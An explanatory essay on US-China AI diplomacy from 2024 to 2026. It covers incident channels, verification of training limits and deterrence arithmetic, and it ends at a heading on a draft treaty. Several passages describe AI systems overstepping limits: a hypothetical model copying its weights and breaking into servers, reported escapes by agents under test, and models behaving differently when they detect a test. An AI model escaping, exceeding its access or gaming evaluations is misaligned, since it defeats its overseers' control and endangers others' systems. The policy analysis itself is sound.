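# Verifiable trust between the United States and China on technology, and the role of the United Nations

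## What the two governments have agreed, and what verification means

The United States and China are the two leading developers of artificial intelligence (AI). Since 2024 their governments have met to discuss AI's risks, issued statements on keeping humans in control of weapons, and agreed to open a line for warning each other of serious accidents. They have not agreed on any limits to the systems either may build, and they have published no method for checking whether they keep their promises.

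If one government decides not to build a dangerous system and its rival secretly builds one, the first must face that system without having its own. Each government therefore wants to know what the other is doing before it holds back. But neither can see the other's work, which happens in company offices and guarded data centres, on computers that outsiders have no right to examine. After visiting Beijing in May 2026, President Trump acknowledged the difficulty of restraint in a Fox News interview, saying it was "a little hard to say, 'Let's put on guardrails,'" while the two countries were competing, but that he still wanted some. The newsletter Geopolitechs reproduced the interview in *China Announces New U.S.-China AI Dialogue After Trump Visit*.

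### Chips, training and model weights

An AI model is stored as a very large file of numbers, called weights. Developers set the weights through training. They run data through the model, measure how far its output is from what they wanted, adjust the weights slightly, and repeat this an enormous number of times. Inference is running the finished model to answer a question or carry out a task. Training and inference both need processing power, or compute, which comes mostly from specialised chips that operators install by the thousand in data centres. A frontier model is one of the most capable at a given time.

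A limit on training AI models is easier to verify than a rule about who may hold a finished model. Training a frontier model ties up a great many expensive chips for weeks or months, and inspectors can look for the chips themselves, the electricity they draw and the heat they give off. A finished model's weights are a file that a thief or an insider can copy, and whoever holds a copy can run the model with far fewer chips than its training took, which leaves very little to monitor. Inference further complicates verification because it can use the same chips as training, in the same buildings.

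The size of a training run is usually a count of arithmetic operations:

operations = number of chips × operations per second per chip × share of capacity in use × seconds

A checker who knows only how many chips a country owns can't tell whether anyone there has crossed a threshold such as 10²⁷ operations. The checker also needs some idea of how long the chips ran and what they were doing. For example, 100,000 chips, each capable of 10¹⁵ operations a second and working at 40% of capacity, would together perform 4 × 10¹⁹ operations a second, or about 3.5 × 10²⁶ in 100 days. To reach 10²⁷, the developer could buy nearly three times as many chips or run the same ones for about 290 days.

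### One pledge, from declaration to guarantee

Suppose each government promises that nobody on its territory will use more than 10²⁷ operations to train a model. How much the other can rely on that promise depends on what comes with it.

A promise with no means of verification is a declaration. It has some value, because officials at home can cite it against a laboratory that wants to go further, and because the government would be embarrassed if it were publicly caught breaking its word. But the other government learns only what its rival was willing to announce.

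The two governments could add a confidence-building measure, a step such as a notification, a hotline or a visit that reduces misreading without limiting what a state may build. For example, each might tell the other before any training run larger than a tenth of the agreed limit. If both were honest, the notice would explain a sudden burst of activity at a data centre. It would do little against a government that meant to cheat, because that government would not report its secret run. The two could also exchange methods for testing models as a confidence-building measure, though this would not show that either side tests all of its models.

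Verification is the gathering and judging of evidence on whether a party is keeping a commitment. Unlike the measures above, it requires some evidence from a source other than the party's own word. For the training limit, that evidence could come from satellite images of data centres and their power supply, records of chip sales, or inspectors who count machines and read logs at a site the party has declared. Someone then has to judge the evidence. Suppose an operator reports a single 100-day run on the hundred thousand chips described above, but electricity records suggest 400 days of continuous work. That is enough for about 1.4 × 10²⁷ operations, which is over the limit, but it doesn't prove a violation because the chips may have spent the other 300 days on inference. Verification provides a degree of confidence, and how much is enough depends on the damage a violation could do before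 anyone noticed it.

A guarantee is an arrangement that penalizes a party for breaking a commitment, or that limits the harm to the other side. A threat to cut off trade is a guarantee of the first kind. A government has the second kind if it keeps its own research teams and spare chips ready so that it could catch up within months.

Verification and guarantees depend on each other. Let G be what a government expects to gain from a secret run, p the chance that the other side detects it, and C the penalty the government would then face. Cheating looks unattractive when p × C is larger than G. Better verification raises p, and a stiffer penalty raises C. Almost no penalty is large enough to deter cheating if p is close to zero, and even certain detection deters nobody if C is close to zero because the injured government can do nothing about the breach. The other side's ability to catch up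 lowers G, because a lead that lasts three months is worth less than one that lasts for years. It also protects the honest side even when detection fails.

### The official record, 2024 to 2026

The two governments held their first formal talks on AI in Geneva on 14 May 2024, during Joe Biden's presidency. The talks produced no commitments to verify. Each side issued its own account, and Geopolitechs found no joint statement, cooperation project or new rules in the public record. It described the meeting as one for "setting up the table". The American delegation, led by the National Security Council and the State Department, raised the misuse of AI, including by China. The Chinese delegation, led by the Foreign Ministry's department for North America and Oceania, objected to American restrictions on China's AI sector, including export controls on chips.

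In November 2024, Biden and Xi Jinping met for the last time as presidents, at the Asia-Pacific Economic Cooperation (APEC) summit in Lima. The White House announced that both sides saw a need to keep any decision to use nuclear weapons under human control. Geopolitechs regards this as the first time the two leaders formally ruled out letting AI decide on a nuclear strike. In the terms set out above, this commitment is a declaration, with no notification, visit or exchange of evidence attached. It would also be hard to verify, because procedures for ordering a nuclear launch are among states' most closely guarded secrets, and satellite images cannot show whether a person or a program made a decision.

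After Trump returned to office in 2025, his administration showed little interest in reviving the talks, according to Geopolitechs, and dealings over AI centred on chips and compute. That changed with his visit to Beijing in May 2026, the first by an American president to China since 2017. The White House's fact sheet of 17 May, *President Donald J. Trump Secures Historic Deals with China* (2026), announced a "constructive relationship of strategic stability". On 19 May Guo Jiakun, a Chinese Foreign Ministry spokesperson, said that the two leaders had agreed to hold intergovernmental talks on AI, according to Xinhua's *China, U.S. agree on intergovernmental dialogue on AI* (2026). The White House had not formally announced the dialogue by then, though Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent had told CNBC that the two "A.I. superpowers" would start talking. Bessent said the aim was a protocol on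 best practices, "to make sure non-state actors don't get ahold of these models". Because this aim concerns third parties, the two governments could make some progress on it without inspecting each other, although each would eventually want to know how well the other's laboratories guard their model weights.

Some news aggregators reported a signed AI safety pact in May or June 2026. Neither government's statements support these reports, and the timing makes them less likely to be true, since the two sides did not hold the first round of the new dialogue until September.

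That round took place in New York on 20 September 2026, alongside trade negotiations. Vice Premier He Lifeng led for China, with Bessent and Trade Representative Jamieson Greer on the American side, according to Caixin's *中美经贸磋商在纽约举行 并就人工智能问题举行对话* (2026). Four days later, a spokesperson for China's Commerce Ministry called it the two countries' first dialogue on AI "under the China-US economic and trade consultation mechanism", according to Global Times' *China, US hold first dialogue on AI* (2026). Diplomats and security officials had run the earlier AI talks in Geneva in 2024, while the lead tariff negotiators ran the New York round. Bessent called the whole meeting "very successful", according to CNA's *US Treasury chief says meeting with China on trade, AI 'very successful'* (2026). The Commerce Ministry listed points of consensus on tariffs, on trade and investment councils and on extending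 an earlier trade arrangement, but on AI it reported only that the dialogue had happened.

The written outcome came at the end of that week, after Xi's state visit to Washington from 23 to 25 September. The seventh item of the numbered list in Xinhua's *China and the United States reach eight deliverables and understandings* (2026) covers AI in three sentences. The two sides set up an AI dialogue "to exchange views on risks and benefits", scheduled the next exchange for November, and agreed to establish "a bilateral communication channel for AI incidents". The White House's *President Donald J. Trump Advances a Fair and Reciprocal Relationship with China* (2026) has matching commitments, which IANS's *Trump, Xi agree to establish AI communication channel* (2026) quotes. Outside its numbered list, the Chinese statement added that the two militaries would conclude a memorandum on crisis communication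 as soon as possible. In a report carried by ABC News, *China and the US agree to set up a new AI safety* (2026), the Associated Press called the one-page Chinese document "light on details".

Both the dialogue and the channel are confidence-building measures, and the AI passages of the two texts do not provide for any checks. The channel depends on each government reporting its own problems. If a Chinese or American laboratory lost control of a model and its government chose not to report it, nothing in the September wording would reveal this. EconoTimes' *U.S.-China AI Talks Are Due in November, but Alert Thresholds Remain Unclear* (2026) noted in mid-November that public statements still did not show who would staff the line or what would follow an alert. Yuyuan Tantian's *中美11月人工智能对话谈什么* (2026), a commentary from an account linked to China's state broadcaster, had already argued on 2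 October that the mechanism could not remain a verbal promise. It called for rules on which events each side must report, how quickly and with what information, and on what should happen when a side fails to report.

In a speech to the National Committee on US-China Relations in New York on 10 November, Bessent described the agenda for the next stage. He expected the two sides to compare how they test advanced models before release and how they keep the technology under human judgment, according to ChinaTechNews' *US-China AI cooperation and competition* (2026), a repost of a Reuters story. He also wanted the dialogue to "prevent a misunderstanding between our two systems". When Trump agreed to the alert system in September, he said he was reluctant to add new guardrails because he wanted to preserve American leadership, according to the same story.

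Trump and Xi met again on 19 November 2026 in Shenzhen, where China was hosting the APEC summit. The understanding on military AI became public the next day, when Bessent described it on CNBC. He worded it in more than one way, according to the Reuters report carried by AsiaOne, *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026). He said humans should always be involved in "any military decisions that SI makes", using the administration's term for AI, short for "super intelligence". He also said that SI should not be "autonomous for major military actions", and later that no major military operation should begin without a human being involved.

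A rule about any military decision would cover a single drone choosing a target in a skirmish, but a rule about major operations probably would not. Bessent did not define "major" or "involvement". Involvement could mean that an officer approves each strike, that an officer can call one off, or only that a commander signed the orders the day before. Until the two governments settle these points, even an inspector with full access would have nothing definite to check for. Nine days after the summit, Udinmwen (2026) observed in *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI* that neither side had explained how the understanding would work. The Shenzhen understanding is so far a declaration, like the one from Lima, but it covers far more than nuclear weapons and its wording is looser.

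### Where the American and Chinese accounts differ

The public record was never based on a single document signed by both governments. Each issued its own account, and these agree more in outline than in wording.

| Occasion | American account | Chinese account |
|---|---|---|
| Geneva, May 2024 | "Candid and constructive"; open channels on AI risk are part of managing competition responsibly | "In-depth, professional, and constructive"; the talks carry out what the leaders had agreed in San Francisco |
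| Beijing, May 2026 | Trump and Bessent mention guardrails and coming talks in interviews | Foreign Ministry announces that the leaders agreed to a dialogue between governments |
| Washington, September 2026 | "Super Intelligence (SI) Dialogue"; next exchange "by November 2026"; channel for SI incidents | "China-U.S. AI Dialogue"; next exchange "in November 2026"; channel for AI incidents |
| Shenzhen, November 2026 | Bessent: humans involved in military decisions, no autonomy for major military action | Xi: the two countries should prevent AI risks and keep AI under human control |

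The September texts are the closest pair, and they differ mostly in vocabulary. Trump prefers "super intelligence" because, he says, the word "artificial" makes the technology sound fake. The White House said that the two leaders had agreed to use the new term, according to CBS News' *Trump and Xi agree to set up AI safety channel* (2026), but the Chinese list published the same day uses "AI" throughout. ChinaTechNews' *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026), which sets the two passages side by side, treats the terms as names for the same thing, and that seems right. Still, many researchers use "superintelligence" only for systems far beyond human ability, so a channel for "SI incidents" could look narrower to them than a channel for "AI incidents". Lawyers would have to remove that doubt before anyone signed a treaty with inspections.

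The Shenzhen accounts differ more. In Xinhua's Russian-language report, *Си Цзиньпин встретился с Д. Трампом в китайском городе Шэньчжэнь* (2026), Xi calls for closer contact and coordination so that AI "always" stays under human control. This principle is broader than Bessent's because it covers civilian systems as well as weapons, but it is less exact because it does not single out military operations. If an American official later complained that a Chinese weapon had acted without a human, Beijing could answer that its published formula was about AI in general, and Washington could use the same defence against a Chinese complaint.

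American statements about Shenzhen also differed. Euronews' *US President Trump rejects global AI regulation* (2026) reported that Trump warned there that regulation could hamper innovation, while Xi called for human control. At the White House on 20 November, Trump told reporters that he and Xi had agreed to draw up AI safety rules together, according to Sputnik's *特朗普表示与习近平主席就制定人工智能领域的共同安全措施达成一致* (2026). Sputnik is a Russian state agency and quoted him in Chinese translation, so his exact words may have been softer. Joint rules would go well beyond the September texts, which provide only for an exchange of views. The general framework also remained a plan. Xinhua's *Xi meets Trump, calling for continued efforts to steer China-U.S. relations* (2026) reported only that the two sides had agreed to map out an action plan for their relationship.

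The two governments have differed for longer over who should write the rules. In 2024 China wanted the United Nations to play the central part in governing AI, and the United States did not endorse that.

### The November round and the Miami summit

It is unclear whether officials held the separate dialogue round that both governments had set for November. According to Wallstreetcn's *中美人工智能对话机制首次会议将何时举行*, a Bloomberg reporter asked the Chinese Foreign Ministry on 8 October when the first meeting would take place and whether senior officials would attend, and spokesperson Mao Ning referred the question to the department in charge. Chinese negotiators had told Yuyuan Tantian that time had been short in September and that they planned to take up specific issues in November. On 17 November EconoTimes still listed the talks as due. A week later, five days after the Shenzhen summit, a caption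 in Caixin's *中美人工智能对话，下一步该谈什么* (2026) again described the next round as set for November.

The exchange that the two governments had in mind may have been the leaders' own meeting. IANS, drawing on the South Korean agency Yonhap, read the White House wording that way in September, and Bessent said before Shenzhen that the summit would advance the dialogue. If so, the November exchange did happen, and its known result is the understanding on military AI. Officials would still have to meet to discuss the technical items that both sides had put forward, such as a common scale of risks and rules for reporting incidents. Gilad Abiri, who wrote the Caixin commentary, proposed that the two sides also discuss what developers must do before they release a system.

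Trump and Xi expect to meet once more in 2026, at the G20 summit in Miami in mid-December. Reuters' preview of the meeting, in a report carried by AsiaOne, discussed tariff cuts and the fate of the trade truce.

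## The case for dialogue and incident warnings without verified limits

Several specialists in the United States and China think the two governments should start with talks and incident warnings, without limits on what either side may build. They argue that neither government yet knows how to make the most advanced systems safe, so each would gain more from learning what the other knows than from a promise it could not check.

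### An exchange instead of a negotiation

In the Brookings Institution commentary *How the US and China can cooperate to reduce urgent AI risks*, MacCarthy and Schonander (2026) call for regular meetings of technical officials where neither side trades concessions. The officials would compare how they test models for a short list of dangers: helping hackers, helping people make biological, chemical or nuclear weapons, and making errors that could cripple critical infrastructure. They would also compare remedies, such as ways of keeping a model inside a closed test environment. Either government could adopt what it found useful without waiting for the other.

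Some other advocates of talks want more than this. Chris McGuire, a former Biden administration official, hopes for agreements that place some constraints on AI development in both countries. The industry analyst Paul Triolo wants the two governments to define red lines, meaning capabilities or uses that neither would permit, in areas such as cyber operations and the theft of models. MacCarthy and Schonander think red lines might come eventually, but only after confidence-building.

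Advocates of dialogue without verified limits take the 2024 Lima statement on human control of nuclear weapons as their model. They say diplomats negotiated when and where to announce it, but not whether to follow it, because each government already wanted humans in charge for its own reasons. Such a promise needs no inspection, but it covers only what both sides would have done anyway, so it is a poor guide to cases where one side could gain a lead by breaking its word.

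In *A Path Forward on AI Safety for the United States and China*, an essay for the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace, Sheehan (2026) calls his version of the approach "AI safety in parallel". Each country would reduce the risks of its own systems for its own security, whatever the other did. Contact between them would make both countries' systems safer by spreading good methods, and would show each government what precautions the other takes. Sheehan argues that leaders who know nothing about a rival's precautions will assume there are none, which makes them more inclined to race.

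Sheehan wants the talks to build each side's confidence in the other's understanding of the risks, without requiring either to trust the other's intentions. If Chinese officials say that they take a risk seriously, the Americans can ask how they test for it, and will soon be able to tell from the answers whether anyone has done the work. But good answers are evidence of competence, not honesty, because a team that knows how to find a dangerous capability also knows which results to leave out of a briefing.

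Sharing test methods carries a risk, because working out how to test for a capability can come close to working out how to build it. Sheehan would share techniques that add far more safety than capability. His example is a method that makes a model 25% safer and 2% more capable, which he would want even an adversary to use. Nobody can measure safety that precisely, so officials would have to judge case by case. Where the details are too sensitive, he suggests sharing only general approaches to testing. He also thinks Americans can learn from China's system of mandatory registration and testing of models, which was built over four years and which he says did not dramatically slow innovation.

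*Beijing and Washington Can Build AI Safety Despite Mutual Distrust* (Xiao, 2026) makes a similar case from the Chinese side. Xiao Qian, who is deputy head of Tsinghua University's Center for International Security and Strategy in Beijing, criticizes both governments. Washington says it wants to discuss shared risks while adding sanctions and export controls. Beijing asks for substantive talks but had not published an agenda for them by September 2026, which left the Americans to propose most of the topics. Xiao would begin with misuse by criminals and terrorists, where the two countries' interests are closest, and suggests voluntary "negative lists" of AI-enabled cyber activities that both consider unacceptable.

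American and Chinese advocates of dialogue disagree about trade restrictions. MacCarthy and Schonander want export controls kept out of the talks, and Sheehan would leave the talks if Chinese officials came only to trade safety measures for chips. The American side took this position in September, when Bessent proposed the alert system with chip controls excluded from negotiation, according to *The US has proposed an AI incident alert system to China* (Stanciuc, 2026). Xiao asks both governments to avoid new sanctions or technology restrictions just before a round of talks, but does not ask for chips in return for cooperation.

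In November, the US Commerce Department tightened China's access to advanced chips, including chips that Chinese companies rent in overseas data centres, three days before Trump and Xi met in Shenzhen, according to the Reuters report carried by AsiaOne. The leaders still reached their understanding on military AI. Their declaration is only partial evidence that dialogue can survive new restrictions, because the presidents had many other reasons to meet. Technical officials have less political cover, and their exchanges may be easier to cancel.

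### How a warning would travel

The argument for an incident channel assumes that prevention will sometimes fail. An article in Lawfare, an American publication on law and national security, describes hotlines as one layer of defence behind prevention. The most detailed public design comes from the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy (IAPS), an American research group. After the Beijing summit in May 2026, *A U.S.-China Communication Channel on AI Incidents*, by Karson Elmgren and Clarissa Koh, proposed a voluntary line that would carry only information. Joining would not oblige either government to stop or change anything.

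The two states would need to agree on which events call for a notice. Elmgren and Koh define an incident as a discrete event in which an AI system malfunctions, behaves unexpectedly, or is misused or tampered with, and so endangers life or property in a way that calls for an urgent, large-scale response. This definition excludes slow problems, such as a model that gradually becomes less accurate. They would also leave clearly hostile acts by one state against the other to separate channels, because a line for reporting accidents would not last long if either side used it to make accusations.

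The threshold is high enough to exclude some of the best-known events of 2026. EconoTimes reported that, according to OpenAI, one of the company's models had entered non-public parts of an Australian government service for health insurance statistics during an internal exercise in June. OpenAI said it had found no evidence of access to individual patients' records. Xiao cites reports that an OpenAI agent under test escaped into systems at Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models, and that an open-source Chinese model helped to contain it. Neither event clearly called for a large-scale response, so it is unclear whether either would have triggered a notice. A lower threshold would bring more early warnings, but it would also overwhelm officials with minor reports and expose more of each country's laboratory work.

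A second IAPS proposal, Godek and Elmgren's *Establishing a U.S.-China AI Risk and Incident Dialogue*, recommends a standing forum that would catch smaller events through regular meetings. The two countries would use it to agree on definitions, share information routinely, set procedures for notices, and review incidents afterwards. Workshop slides from NIST, the American standards agency, also distinguish routine sharing from urgent notices. The slides, *Information Sharing, Incident Reporting, and Incident Response for Frontier AI Risks* (2026), describe information sharing as continuous learning among many parties, and incident reporting as a formal notice to a designated authority.

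The people at each end must be able to understand a technical message and have the authority to act on it. Xiao describes an "expertise-authority gap", in which companies and universities know the most about frontier models but governments manage crises. Elmgren and Koh suggest pairing a diplomatic body with a technical one on each side. The State Department would work with the Center for AI Standards and Innovation, which already tests American companies' models before release. China's Foreign Ministry would work with the Cyberspace Administration of China, the country's main AI regulator.

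Mismatched delegations hampered the 2024 talks in Geneva. MacCarthy and Schonander report that the Americans sent technical experts while the Chinese sent political and foreign policy officials, and that the discussion drifted into politics and trade. The problem with the September 2026 round in New York was that trade negotiators led both delegations. Xiao's more modest proposal is to name emergency contact points in the relevant agencies first and build a fuller crisis system around them later.

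Elmgren and Koh would limit notices to technical facts, leaving out blame and intelligence. A standard form would help, and they suggest drawing on existing ones such as the reporting framework of the Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development (OECD). Speed matters as much as wording, but the existing US-China Defense Telephone Link, a line between the two defence ministries, requires 48 hours' notice to set up a call.

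### An escaped model in both countries

Suppose that a model under test at a Chinese company copies its own weights to rented servers in China and the United States, then uses stolen passwords to reach more machines. If the weights take up one terabyte and the connection carries ten gigabits a second, each copy takes 800 seconds, or about 13 minutes:

8 × 10¹² bits ÷ 10¹⁰ bits per second = 800 seconds

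That single connection could send out 216 copies in the 48 hours needed to arrange a call on the defence line. Not all of them would run, because each would need a server with suitable chips, but a warning after two days would come too late to stop the spread.

The company's engineers would first have to notice the escape and tell their regulator. The regulator would then decide whether the escape met the threshold, probably before knowing the cause or the extent of the damage. A warning would be most useful in the first hours, so a sensible procedure would let officials send a short notice before they were certain and correct it later.

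That first notice might give the time of discovery, the addresses of servers the model had contacted, and the method it was using to break in. It could also include a digital fingerprint of the weights, a short code computed from the file. American data-centre operators could then search for matching files without receiving the weights themselves, although they would miss any copy the model had altered. The method of entry would be the most useful part for defenders but the most awkward for China to send, since it might also work against Chinese systems.

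American officials could check some of the notice within hours, and would have to take the rest on trust.

| Statement in the Chinese notice | What American officials could confirm | What they would have to believe |
|---|---|---|
| The model is on these American servers | Operators can inspect the machines and compare the files | Very little |
| These are all the servers it has reached | Operators can look for the same traffic elsewhere in the United States | That the list for China and other countries is complete |
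| The copies in China are shut down | Attacks from known Chinese addresses have stopped | That no copy is still running quietly |
| The model cannot help to make weapons | Engineers can test a copy they have seized | That the seized copy is the full model |
| The escape was an accident | Behaviour on American servers may fit the story | What the company's own logs and staff would show about the cause |

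The last row matters most for avoiding a conflict. Xiao warns that a government with little time and little trust may mistake a technical failure for an attack. A prompt notice would help because it reveals where the software came from, which a state that meant to attack would usually hide. But an attacker who expected the Americans to trace the software anyway could send a notice as cover.

The table also shows a reason not to send a warning. By telling the Americans where to look, the Chinese government would lead them to a working copy of one of its companies' best models. That would give away little if the company had already published the weights, as most Chinese developers do. American companies keep their strongest models closed, so Washington would give away more by sending Beijing the same warning. A voluntary channel does not offset that loss, and the two governments could reasonably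 disagree about when a warning was worth the loss.

After the first exchange, the American and Chinese authorities would each get operators on their own territory to isolate infected machines. They would use the line to share updates and, if it worked well, to ask that certain servers be left running long enough to trace the copies. Under Godek and Elmgren's plan, the two sides would meet afterwards to review the incident. The Americans could then compare the Chinese account with what they had found on their own servers, which might expose a false notice, though perhaps months later.

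### What naval agreements and hotlines achieved

The best-known precedent is the Incidents at Sea Agreement, which the United States and the Soviet Union signed in Moscow on 25 May 1972. For years, their warships and aircraft had shadowed one another at close range and sometimes collided. Neither side had to give up any ships, but commanders had to keep clear of the other side's formations, could not simulate attacks on its ships, and used agreed signals to show what they were doing. Each government gave several days' notice of exercises that might endanger ships or aircraft. The two sides exchanged information about incidents through naval attachés and met every year to review them.

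The annual meetings continued after the Soviet invasion of Afghanistan in 1979, which supports the claim that narrow, professional contact can outlast a political crisis. The agreement did not end deliberate confrontations. In 1988 Soviet vessels bumped two American warships in the Black Sea during a dispute over the right of passage through coastal waters.

The 1972 agreement is an encouraging precedent for AI, but it differs from an incident channel in two ways. First, it contained rules of conduct, so the officers at the annual meeting could ask whether a captain had broken one. Second, a near-collision has witnesses on both ships, with photographs and radar records, whereas an AI accident may leave evidence only on the developer's machines. The escaped model is the favourable case because it left copies in both countries. If it had damaged only Chinese systems, American officials might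 never have learned of it.

The United States and China signed a weaker arrangement, the Military Maritime Consultative Agreement, in January 1998. It provided for regular talks on safety at sea but no detailed rules for encounters, and the two defence ministries added voluntary rules only in 2014. In 2001, a Chinese fighter and an American surveillance aircraft collided near Hainan Island. Elmgren and Koh report that the Americans called on the hotline between Beijing and Washington and nobody answered. Nobody had answered in 1999 either, after American aircraft bombed the Chinese embassy in Belgrade.

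Later crises followed a similar pattern. Beijing left the defence line unused during House Speaker Nancy Pelosi's visit to Taiwan in 2022, and again in 2023 when a Chinese balloon crossed the United States. After the Pelosi visit it also cancelled several military dialogues, including the maritime talks, which did not resume until April 2024. The lines worked technically, but Chinese leaders refused to talk as a way of showing displeasure.

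Elmgren and Koh conclude that civilian agencies should run an AI channel because military contacts are especially sensitive to politics. The events of August 2022 only partly support this. When China's Foreign Ministry cancelled military talks that month, the same announcement suspended civilian cooperation, including climate talks and work against drug trafficking. Having civilian agencies run the channel may lower the risk of suspension, but it would not have protected the channel then.

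Godek and Elmgren read the same record more hopefully. They use the maritime talks as a model because the two sides kept returning to them, and they conclude that such dialogues last when meetings are regular, the subject is narrow and both governments see some value in attending. That is a fair description of ordinary years, but an incident channel has to work in a crisis, which may come during a dispute over Taiwan.

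### Silence, false reassurance and the habit of talking

Critics object that a warning line without thresholds or checks can fail without its users noticing. In a *Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists* article summarised by EconoTimes, Christopher LaRoche argues that the two countries have no shared criteria for when an incident warrants a notice and no common understanding of what to do next. Even with the line in place, one side could therefore mistake a technical event for an attack.

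Silence is also hard to interpret. It could mean that nothing has happened, that a company has hidden an accident from its own government, or that the government has decided to say nothing. Suppose American officials put the chance of a serious Chinese incident in a given month at 20%, and think Beijing would report one half the time. After a month without a notice, they should lower their estimate to about 11%:

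(0.2 × 0.5) ÷ (0.2 × 0.5 + 0.8) ≈ 0.11

If they think Beijing would report one incident in ten, a silent month should lower their estimate only to about 18%. Officials who have received several honest notices about small accidents may come to treat silence as good news, but a government could report small accidents faithfully and still hide a large one.

Elmgren and Koh, who defend the channel, concede that both countries' domestic systems for reporting AI incidents are underdeveloped, so either government might not learn of an accident in time to report it. They would still start building the channel now, because it will take time and the risks are growing quickly. Regular use would at least show whether each government responds. They also see signs that the two governments' fears are converging, which would give both a reason to keep the channel open. China's 2025 national emergency plan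 lists AI security incidents alongside earthquakes and epidemics, and Washington moved towards closer oversight after Anthropic limited the release of Mythos, a model that had found previously unknown software flaws.

The broader reply is that officials must get used to talking before they can agree on anything stricter. Kelly, Mishra and Murphy (2026) call for such a "habit of talking" in *Before the first AI crisis*, written for the Institute for Security and Technology. Unofficial meetings, known as Track II, have partly kept up that habit. Brookings and Xiao's centre at Tsinghua have brought together American and Chinese experts on AI and national security since 2019. In spring 2026, with official AI talks still suspended, three American specialists went to China to discuss the danger of losing control of AI (Kelly, Beall and Elmgren, 2026, *Ahead of Beijing*). Participants can speak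 more freely than officials, but they cannot commit a government or order a company to shut down a server. Xiao says even these meetings have become harder to arrange, and wants them held online or in third countries so that researchers need not fear trouble over future travel.

The historical evidence for the reply is mixed. The United States and the Soviet Union had a hotline from 1963, nine years before they first agreed to limit long-range nuclear weapons, so some contact did come first. But they negotiated those limits in parallel with the Incidents at Sea Agreement and signed them the day after it. The United States and China have held maritime talks on and off since 1998, and the talks have not led to limits on either navy. Contact may make a stricter agreement easier to reach, but the two governments don't need years of contact before they start work on one.

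Sheehan acknowledges that safety in parallel "might well prove insufficient" and says the two countries would then have to adapt quickly. That would be difficult if they had done nothing else in the meantime, because methods for checking a limit on AI also take years to develop and test. Elmgren and Koh's argument for opening a warning line before a crisis applies equally to developing these methods.

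## The case for a verified agreement between Washington and Beijing

Dong (2026), in *Safety of AI needs proof, not promises*, argues that the United States and China should build ways for each side to gather its own evidence on AI safety now, while trust is scarce. Dong Ting, who works at the same Tsinghua centre as Xiao Qian, says "the order is wrong" in the common suggestion that the two countries rebuild trust before cooperating on AI safety. Dong points out that Washington and Moscow limited their arms during the Cold War without trusting each other. Satellites, seismic monitoring and inspectors gave each side its own evidence.

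Dong argues that Washington and Beijing each have a reasonable complaint that goodwill cannot resolve. Chinese officials see American institutions writing safety standards around the closed models of American companies, and they can't tell which parts serve safety and which serve industrial policy. Dong's example is Anthropic's Mythos, which only selected institutions could use at first. American officials see a Chinese safety pledge that nobody outside China can check. A test run by a third party and repeatable by either side would partly address both complaints.

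Dong would have evaluators test models for dangerous abilities before release, such as writing attack code or deceiving people. After release, operators would keep records of which model ran and what it did, in a form that would reveal any tampering. Dong admits that AI is harder to check than missiles, since models change quickly and may behave differently when they recognise a test, so the checks would have to be continuous. Dong does not propose a limit on what either country may build, so a reader could accept the whole argument and still want only verified safety tests.

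Work on the tools can begin before the governments settle that question. *In Which Areas of Technical AI Safety Could Geopolitical Rivals Cooperate?* (Bucknall, Siddiqui and colleagues, 2025) compares several fields of research and finds that verification methods may suit cooperation between rivals particularly well. Other fields carry more risk. Joint work on testing for biological weapons, for example, could leak national security secrets. Bucknall and colleagues also warn that a partner could plant a hidden flaw in anything the two sides build together. That danger also applies to verification tools, so each country would probably insist on taking apart any device it relied on.

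### Why two countries could start

The argument for a two-country deal is that the United States and China have most of the world's large-scale AI computing power. According to *A summer of AI summits reveals a widening US-China divide* (Tanner, Kerry and colleagues, 2026), a UN scientific panel of 40 experts found that the United States has roughly 75% of the computing power of the world's 500 largest AI supercomputers and China about 15%. The two governments could therefore put about nine-tenths of that capacity under agreed limits. All other countries combined have less of it than China, so a treaty among them alone would do very little to slow the most advanced work.

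These percentages cover only large known machines, leaving out smaller clusters and any site a government has hidden. They also describe a single moment and don't show who rents the capacity. The Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), an American group that expects superintelligence to cause human extinction if developers build it with today's methods, estimated in late 2025 that an American pause would last about six months before the nearest Chinese company caught up. A joint American and Chinese pause, with no enforcement elsewhere, might last a couple of years. If that is roughly right, a two-country agreement would buy time to bring in other states, but it could not last long without them.

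### When detection changes a government's decision

Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026) described companies that would like to slow down as caught in a prisoner's dilemma. Each side does better by racing, whatever the other does, although both would prefer that neither raced. Two governments that have promised to limit training face the same temptation to race, and verification is meant to remove it.

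Count the value of keeping the promise as zero. A government that cheats and escapes detection gains g, and one that cheats and is caught loses l. If the chance of detection is p, cheating is worth on average:

(1 − p) × g − p × l

This is zero or less, so that a government has no reason to cheat, when:

p ≥ g ÷ (g + l)

If cheating brings a gain of 4 when undetected and a loss of 6 when caught, a 40% chance of detection is enough to deter it. If AI advances and the gain from a secret lead rises to 14, the required chance rises to 70%. Inspectors who detect cheating 40% of the time would then no longer be good enough, with no decline in their work. To bring the required chance back to 40%, the parties would have to raise the loss from 6 to 21.

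Nobody can measure g, and much of the disagreement over whether verification could suffice comes from different estimates of it. A leader who thinks superintelligence would kill everyone, including its makers, gains nothing by building it in secret and would hold back even without inspectors. A leader who expects the first country with superintelligence to dominate the rest would accept a high risk of being caught building it. Each government has to plan for the possibility that the other's leader holds the second view.

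The calculation also assumes that the cheater is caught early enough to lose the gain. If it has already finished the model, it keeps the gain of 4 and suffers the loss of 6. The earlier comparison of p × C with G described this case, and the necessary chance of detection is g ÷ l, or about 67%. When the gain is 14, even certain detection would not deter the cheater, which would still come out 8 ahead. The timing of inspections can therefore matter more than their thoroughness. A run of 10²⁷ operations on the 100,000 chips described earlier would take about 290 days. Inspectors who found it on day 100 could stop it about a third of the way through, but on day 300 they would find a finished model and perhaps several copies.

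False alarms weaken deterrence from the other direction. If the parties wrongly punish an honest government with probability q, honesty has a cost too, and the condition becomes:

p ≥ (g + q × l) ÷ (g + l)

In the first example, a 20% risk of wrongful punishment raises the required chance of detection from 40% to 52%. Alarms also lose their force if most of them are wrong. Suppose there is a 5% chance that a government is cheating in a given year, and that the checks catch 70% of cheats but also accuse 10% of honest governments. When an alarm sounds, the chance that it is real is only about 27%:

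(0.05 × 0.7) ÷ (0.05 × 0.7 + 0.95 × 0.1) ≈ 0.27

Few presidents would break off trade on those odds, and a rival who knew this would have little fear of the penalty. An agreement would need a second step, such as a prompt visit to the suspected site, that could settle most alarms before anyone had to decide on punishment.

### MIRI's draft treaty

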